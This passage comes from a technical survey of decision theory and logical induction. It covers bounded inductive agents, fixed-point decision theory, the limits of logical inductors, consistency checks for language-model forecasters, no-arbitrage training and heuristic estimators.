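
*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids conditional expectations. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions, each time choosing from a finite set of options and getting a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to options the agent doesn't choose, so it needs no counterfactuals about them.

The agent learns from a list of *hypotheses*. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent makes its own choice and its own estimate of the reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call it a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, if it satisfies two conditions:

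- *No overestimation.* Let eₜ be its estimate in round t and rₜ its reward. For every ε > 0, the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds is at most ε for all large enough T.
- *Coverage.* Suppose a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent must then have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendations in some set of rounds. The record of the hypothesis is the sum of reward minus promise over those tests, and it must tend to minus infinity along the rounds in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate.

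The agent may keep rejecting an attractive promise only if tests keep showing that the hypothesis behind it breaks its promises. In the five-and-ten problem, one hypothesis recommends taking the ten and promises a reward of 1. It keeps its promise in every test, so its record never falls below zero, and the agent can estimate less than 1 only finitely many times. Since the agent must not overestimate, its average reward approaches 1, which requires the proportion of rounds in which it takes the ten to approach 100%.

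The pessimist cannot stop this, because a hypothesis can compete only by promising a reward for its own recommendation. It cannot bet that another option is bad, whereas a trader in Garrabrant's market could bet against the ten and get a refund when the agent took the five.

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as 1/(n·i²) dollars for hypothesis i in round n. With these amounts, each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit over time, but the total given to all hypotheses in a single round keeps shrinking.

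Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends taking the five dollars and promises a reward of 0.5, and hypothesis 2 recommends taking the ten and promises a reward of 1. Both start with no wealth, and hypothesis 1 wins the first tie.

| Round | Bid for the five | Bid for the ten | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | five |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | five |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | five |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | five |
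| 5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | ten |
| 6 onwards | 0.50 | 1.00 | ten |

In round 5, hypothesis 2 can outbid its rival for the first time. It pays 0.52, receives 1, and can afford its full bid from then on. With more hypotheses in the auction, some would promise more reward than they could deliver, but they would lose money each time.

The order of the list still affects how long this takes. If the hypothesis that recommends the ten were number 10, its allowance would not reach 0.5 until about round 3 × 10^21. Replacing n with its square root in the allowance formula would reduce this to about round 660 and still satisfy the proof's requirements, but it would also give bad hypotheses more money for tests. Unlike in Garrabrant's market, no order can keep the agent choosing the five forever.

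Oesterheld and colleagues prove five main results:

- If a program can list the hypotheses and each runs within a given time limit, an algorithm can compute a BRIA. It needs more time than that limit by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes.
- A BRIA generally cannot run within the same limit as its hypotheses. If it could, some hypothesis could predict its choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test it.
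- If a quick method can always identify an option that guarantees some reward, the agent earns at least that much on average.
- If an option's rewards look random to anything with the agent's computing power, the agent earns at least their mean. For example, it learns to prefer a certain 60 cents to a dollar that depends on a remote binary digit of π.
- Two BRIAs that play a game repeatedly can settle on any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee by a fixed choice. This includes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, although each agent considers only its current reward.

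The result about guaranteed rewards also applies to choices other than the one between five dollars and ten. Suppose an agent can take 50 cents, or an option that pays $1 if the agent's own program chooses the 50 cents and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it was going to choose and see that the other was better, which is a contradiction. A BRIA tests the 50 cents, finds that it always pays, and learns to take it nearly every time.

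This agent arguably misses out on 50 cents each round. Many theories of learning require an agent to minimise such *regret*, the shortfall from the best option available. Oesterheld and colleagues object with an example in which a predictor sets the rewards. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes it, and option 2 pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 3/4, but its regret is 1/4 because option 2 would have paid 1. Always taking option 2 leaves no regret but earns only 1/4, so minimising regret would reduce the agent's reward by two thirds.

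Hypotheses must make promises because the choice of rounds in which an agent tests them can bias its comparison. Suppose half the rounds offer rewards of 0.3 or 0.4, and the others offer 0.6 or 0.9. An agent that tests "take the larger reward" only in the poorer rounds and "take the smaller reward" only in the richer rounds will average 0.4 from the first and 0.6 from the second, and wrongly conclude that taking the smaller reward is better. Comparing each reward with a promise made for that round removes this bias.

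A BRIA solves the problem of untaken actions by testing them, so it has some of the same drawbacks as an exploring agent. It may have to test a harmful recommendation if the promised reward is high enough, and the theorems do not cover harm that ruins all later rounds. The theorems also do not solve the problem of the hidden bit. In any one round, the agent can guarantee itself only $10, so the theorem on guaranteed rewards does not require it to follow the policy that averages $57.50.

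The theory also judges each choice only by its immediate reward, and is hard to extend to long plans. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss that later pays $15 for heads and $5 for tails. A bidder should be willing to pay $10 for the right to the reward. But if others can force a sale after the toss, a rival will buy the right for just over $10 when the coin lands heads and leave the first bidder with $5 when it lands tails. The first bidder then expects only about $7.50, so an action worth $8 may win the auction instead. If the auction forbids forced sales, a rich early bidder can keep control of a long series of decisions and shut out better plans.

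### Actions as beliefs that make themselves true

*FixDT* (short for "fixed-point decision theory") describes a different kind of decision, in which the agent chooses what to believe about its own action. Demski credits much of the theory to Garrabrant and Eisenstat. The agent has a map f from probabilities to probabilities, where f(p) gives the probabilities that would hold if the agent believed p. The agent may adopt only beliefs that would be correct once adopted, meaning p = f(p). It chooses whichever of these fixed points has the highest expected utility.

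Suppose a robot's arm takes the ten if the robot gives "I take the ten" a probability above 1/2, and takes the five if the probability is below 1/2. The arm then takes whichever amount the robot is certain it will take. The robot adopts the belief that earns it $10, so the arm takes the ten. The robot doesn't need a separate list of actions, since an action is just something in the environment that responds to what the robot believes.

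The robot still has to learn what its beliefs control, so it faces the problem of untaken actions again. Suppose the arm takes the ten with exactly the probability p that the robot assigns to taking it. Every p is then a fixed point. Now add a false hypothesis that the true probability is always p/2. If the robot gives this hypothesis any weight, the only remaining fixed point is zero, so the robot takes the five. At zero, the false hypothesis and the true one make the same prediction, so no observation can count against the false one.

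Demski sees some hope when the arm exaggerates the robot's beliefs, as it does with a threshold at 1/2. If the robot is 90% sure it will take the ten, the arm always takes it, so hypotheses that push the probability upwards gain weight. The robot can probably learn such fixed points, but they may be bad. A designer could also make the arm favour better outcomes, but an arm that can do this well is making the decision itself. Demski thinks BRIAs may be the best remedy for the problem of untaken actions, but doesn't propose a specific way to combine them with *FixDT*.

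Richard Ngo's *Agents as webs of beliefs* also treats actions as beliefs that an actuator makes true. Ngo objects that searching for the best fixed point brings back the comparison of actions that causes the five-and-ten problem. He proposes instead that an agent's desires push its beliefs in good outcomes slightly upward. Suppose a runner has a 36% chance of winning a race after training and a 4% chance without it, and gives a 25% probability to training. The overall chance of winning is 12%. Evidence fixes the 36% and the 4%, but whatever the runner believes about training comes true. The push therefore acts mainly on that belief, and can raise it to nearly 100%. This account depends on the conditional beliefs being right. If the agent is convinced that taking the ten would pay nothing, the same push makes it take the five. Ngo also acknowledges that an agent might get stuck with a poor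 set of mutually consistent beliefs.

*An informal definition of goals for embedded agents* defines an agent's goals as events that the agent considers probable only because it will act to bring them about. By this definition, getting $5 is a goal of Garrabrant's agent.

A more radical proposal is that the agent which always takes the five makes no mistake, because the order of its inductor's traders expresses its preferences and a utility function that favours the ten does not describe it. A designer who wants an agent that takes the ten can reorder the traders. The proposal has some appeal, because many orders satisfy the logical induction criterion and they can lead to different behaviour. But with the same traders and starting wealth, the agent switches to the ten after exploring it seven times. Someone who preferred the five would not change their mind on finding that the ten pays $10,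 so the order of the traders here looks more like an untested false belief than a preference.

The idea that actions are beliefs also raises a worry about choice. If an agent's sense of choosing is just its uncertainty about where its own beliefs will lead, it has less choice as those beliefs settle. An inductor that faces the same two bills every day comes to know in advance which one it will take, so on this account it loses its agency as its beliefs approach their limit. One possible response draws on the probabilistic logic of 2013, in which a reasoner always keeps an infinitesimal uncertainty about its own probabilities and more than one assignment of probabilities may be consistent. Nobody has yet developed this into a theory of choice.

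Demski and Garrabrant's discussion suggests that certainty about one's action need not be harmful. People know they will take the ten, and may think they would have to be blind to take the five. This belief about the five is strange, but they still take the ten. The agent in the five-and-ten problem is equally certain about what it will do, but its false belief about the ten leads it to take the five, so it never finds out that the belief is wrong.

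## What a finite computer can get from the idea

An agent choosing between two bills has to choose on a particular day. But a market can set every price to zero on day 23 and still be a logical inductor, because the criterion allows bad prices on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *closure under finite perturbations*.

The proof has to account for traders whose orders depend on old prices. Suppose a trader exploits the original market by buying, every day, a number of shares equal to φ's price on day 1. Changing that price would change the trader's orders on every later day. The proof therefore uses a copy of the trader with the original prices of the altered days written into its program. Once those days are over, the copy places the same orders as the trader did in the original market. Their net worths differ by at most a fixed amount, so the copy exploits the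 altered market. Garrabrant and colleagues also use this result in their proof that conditional prices form a logical inductor, where they replace a finite number of prices that are too low for the argument with $1.

A machine that eventually wears out could therefore quote nonsensical prices for as long as it runs without violating the criterion. The 2016 algorithm offers a stronger guarantee, because its limits on traders' gains hold every day. Suppose trader number 10 buys shares in underpriced theorems one at a time, for 90 cents or less. It can gain at most $6,144 and makes at least 10 cents on each share, so it buys fewer than 61,440 of them. This limits the number of such pricing mistakes, but they could still occur at any time.

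Most traders also join very late. If the designer lists them by the length of their programs, a program of 100 bits may be near position 2^100, and the algorithm adds it around day 10^30. Even if the algorithm computed one day of prices per second, reaching that day would take almost three trillion times the age of the universe.

### Why no program can say how long learning takes

Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time for their algorithm, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm tries traders and fractions. They expect that, for logical inductors in general, more computing per day makes prices converge in fewer days. However, they prove that no inductor's learning time has a general computable bound.

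Suppose a program could compute a function f with the following property. For any theorem φ and any margin ε, the price of φ stays above 1 − ε after day f(φ, ε). Another program could then decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of φ. If one turns up, answer yes.
2. Look for a whole number b and a day n after day f(φ, 1/b) on which φ costs at most 1 − 1/b. If they turn up, answer no.

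If φ is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds, and the definition of f ensures that the other search never does. If φ is not a theorem, the non-dogmatism theorem implies that its final price is below $1. If that price is 97 cents, for example, the second search with b = 50 finds a late day on which φ costs at most 98 cents. A program that computed f could therefore use the two searches to decide whether φ is a theorem. No program can do this for every sentence of a theory that can describe arbitrary programs, so no program can compute f.

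Provability induction has the same limitation. A sequence can repeat a single theorem forever, so a computable bound that worked for every sequence of theorems would also provide f. The argument does not rule out useful bounds for narrower classes, such as sentences whose proofs have a known maximum length, because a program can already decide which of those are theorems.

### A proof that something is possible

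One objection is that logical induction is supposed to help explain agents too small to work out everything their beliefs imply, but its algorithm needs more computing than any agent has. Suppose one day's order covers 20 sentences, and the algorithm tries only prices in whole cents. There are about 10^40 price lists, and checking each one can take about a million calculations. A more efficient search could help, but no logical inductor can run in polynomial time, because its traders could then reproduce its calculations.

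Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use and should be compared with Solomonoff induction. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but its basic method of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in machine learning. They also suggest that logical inductors could replace the logically omniscient reasoners in economics and game theory. Engineers could compare a practical system with an ideal that is known to behave well.

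Logical induction is valuable as an existence proof. Sawin and Demski had shown that no program can satisfy certain desirable requirements together, so it was worth finding out which ones a program can satisfy, and even a very slow algorithm is enough to show this.

The defence is weaker as a reason to expect practical versions. An approximation usually leaves out whatever contributes little, but a trader whose gains grow without limit still has unlimited gains when the market gives it a weight of 10^−30. A market that ignores traders far down the list is therefore not a logical inductor, even approximately. This may not matter much for an agent with a limited lifespan, since traders with such small weights would usually have almost no effect on its prices.

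The price-setting method also works with a short list of traders. If a market sets prices against ten chosen traders, it still limits what each can gain, but most of the theorems no longer hold, because each depends on particular traders being in the list. Garrabrant and colleagues propose an experiment with a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders, using a standard method such as gradient descent to find approximately stable prices. They leave open whether such a system would learn logical patterns well.

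### A market built to beat one trader

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a computable market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. Because this result covers only polynomial-time traders, it does not conflict with *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, which proves that a trader can profit at every step from any computable market whose prices always move. That trader runs the market's program to find the next price, then buys or sells accordingly.

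The trader has different amounts of time in the two results. In the 2026 result, it has the market's program and unlimited time to run it. A polynomial-time trader doesn't have enough time to run a logical inductor's program. The price of each sentence in a logical inductor also converges, so the trader isn't guaranteed another large price movement to profit from.

The paper's main theorem reverses the order of play, so that someone fixes a trader's program first and then builds a market to beat it. At each step, the market runs the program to find the trader's position, then moves the price by a fixed percentage in the opposite direction. Suppose the price starts at $100 and moves by 10% each time. If the trader holds one share, the price falls to $90 and the trader loses $10. If the trader then sells one share short, the price rises to $99 and the trader loses another $9. If the trader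 then holds no position, it neither gains nor loses.

| Trader's position | Price moves | Trader's result |
|---|---|---|
| holds one share | from $100 to $90 | loses $10 |
| has sold one share short | from $90 to $99 | loses $9 |
| none | from $99 to $108.90 | 0 |

The trader loses on every active position, however much computing time it has and even with no trading fees, so no trader can guarantee a profit in every market. The construction requires the trader's program to give exact fractions. If the program gives only better and better approximations, the construction may never determine whether a position is exactly zero. Some traders that give only approximations win at least one step on every computable path that moves by the fixed percentage, but for each of them there is a path on which it is never ahead overall.

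This theorem is consistent with the 2016 result but does not imply it. Each countermarket has to beat only one trader, and another trader may profit from it. For example, a trader that took the opposite positions in the table would make $19. A logical inductor has to withstand all polynomial-time traders at once, so it only keeps their gains finite. It also can't move prices freely, because its shares pay out according to which sentences are true.

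### Looking for guaranteed profits in forecasts

Practical work has used much shorter lists of bets. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether someone could make a guaranteed profit by betting against a language model's forecasts. They did this because a forecast about 2028 can be checked for consistency with the model's other forecasts now, years before anyone can check whether it was right.

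They used ten checks. For example, a claim and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1, and P(A) times P(B given A) should equal P(A and B). For each check, they imagined a market maker that opens at the model's probabilities and adjusts its prices as people trade. They then calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. If the model gives p to a claim and q to its negation, this profit is

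−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The measure penalises errors near certainty more heavily. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give a value of about 0.01, the threshold used for a violation. Probabilities of 89% and 1% give about 0.057, although both totals miss 100% by ten percentage points.

Paleka and colleagues ran the checks on versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1 models, mostly with 5,000 sets of related questions per forecaster. On questions from forecasting websites, o1-mini failed the negation check 58% of the time and gave inconsistent answers to paraphrases 56% of the time. These models date from 2024, so the failure rates may not apply to current ones.

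They also compared inconsistency with the Brier score, which is the average squared error of a forecaster's probabilities. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

| Measure compared with the Brier score | Website questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Inconsistent negations | 0.60 | −0.36 |
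| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Together, the checks were only slightly better than an ordinary knowledge test at predicting which models forecast well. The conditional check alone did much better, but some of its correlation with forecasting skill may arise because more capable models do better at both tasks.

If inconsistency caused inaccuracy, correcting it should improve the forecasts. To test this, Paleka and colleagues generated related questions for GPT-4o-mini and replaced its answers with the consistent probabilities that a profit-seeking trader would bring about. The corrected forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. Forecasts can pass several of the checks without being useful, as they would if every answer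 were 50%.

### Training a model against bettors

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) builds the bettors into training. Checking that a whole set of beliefs is coherent is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But checking for a guaranteed profit from bets on at most k related claims is fast when k is fixed. Dragonevskiy defines degrees of understanding by how large k is and how small the largest guaranteed profit is.

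One argument in the paper is that learning to imitate text can produce inconsistent probabilities. Suppose that half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim, and half from an author who denies it. Each author uses their own typical style 60% of the time and the other's style 40%. A perfect imitator then gives the claim a probability of 60% in the first author's typical style and 40% in the second's. A bettor who asks about the claim in both styles can sell the imitator a share at 60 cents, buy one at 40, and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. The two probabilities differ because style is evidence about which author wrote a training text, but a user's choice of wording is not evidence about whether the claim is true.

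Dragonevskiy first measured four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and set in advance a rule that the project would stop if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 per dollar staked. It was below that for every model. A later look at the data found larger profits from asking the same question in two formats, one in Russian and one in English, averaging 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.06 for the largest. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities but not about the heights of mountains. Its consistency within a single format was also partly misleading, because the model was nearly certain of almost every answer.

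In the first training experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on facts with a penalty equal to the best bettor's profit. This reduced the median profit from negation from 0.237 to 0.003, whereas training on the facts alone raised it to 0.331. But in two of the four runs, the model's probabilities stopped tracking the truth. Some of the failed models assigned 50% to every claim, while others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but not with the facts. The next experiment added a calibration term, which penalised wrong probabilities for claims whose truth was known.

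| | Before training | Trained on facts only | With calibration and the bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit from negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit from two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Mean profit from transitivity, without training on it | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

Eight of the ten runs with the bettor were stable. The calibration term alone reduced profits from negation to 0.118 but did not reduce the differences between formats, so the bettor was responsible for narrowing those differences. Dragonevskiy found similar gains in a model from another family. With the largest model, one run in four collapsed under the original settings, but none of four runs did under two alternative settings. In another test, a small network had to find the profitable bets among decoys and learned to put 75% of its money on real ones.

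Like a logical inductor's traders, these bettors can correct a relationship between claims without knowing which claims are true. But they profit only from contradictions that guarantee a gain immediately. A model that gave 50% to every theorem and 50% to its negation would pass the negation check forever. A logical inductor could not keep giving 50% to a quickly generated sequence of theorems, because its deductive process keeps settling the bets. The calibration term partly replaces this settling, but only for facts whose answers the trainer already has. Neither method has a theorem that covers new patterns or the model's beliefs about its own probabilities.

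### Estimates from heuristic arguments

A different approach is to start with an estimate that takes little computation and correct it when someone finds a reason to. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study arguments that treat two quantities as independent until there is a reason to think otherwise.

Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, are an example. A number N near 10^100 has about a 1 in 230 chance of being prime. If N and N + 2 were independent, the chance that both are prime would be about 1 in 53,000. But N and N + 2 are either both even or both odd, which doubles the chance to about 1 in 26,500. Accounting for divisibility by 3 multiplies it by 3/4, giving about 1 in 35,300. Each step takes little work, and the estimate is usable at every stage.

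Christiano and colleagues want a *heuristic estimator*, an algorithm that estimates a quantity from a set of such arguments. A logical inductor has to search for patterns among all its traders, but a heuristic estimator is given its arguments. However, a misleading choice of arguments can push an estimate in any direction. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the intuitively valid arguments without accepting spurious ones.

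*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. If it estimates a quantity at 10 but expects further arguments to raise the estimate to 12, its estimate should already be 12. Logical inductors satisfy a similar condition, but only in the limit.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues wrote the 2022 paper, has since moved to a narrower question. A visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), describes a year of work organised around the *matching sampling principle*. The talk *Low probability estimation* explains this as a conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the quantity's underlying structure can do at least as well. Sampling is hard to beat for common events, since 10,000 samples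 estimate a probability near 50% to within about half a percentage point. It is much worse for rare events, because one with a one-in-a-million chance turns up only about once in a million samples. In ARC's work on such events, methods that used the model's internals beat simple sampling.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the principle has led to many concrete technical problems. The center reports methods that are competitive with sampling on several problems involving products of random quantities. It has also started a public contest to improve its estimates for simple neural networks with random weights. *returning to arc* describes its new executive director's plan to spend six months on finding explanations of how neural networks behave and using them to detect misalignment. These are much easier targets than a general heuristic estimator,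 but researchers can measure progress on them by comparing an estimate with sampling that uses the same amount of computation.
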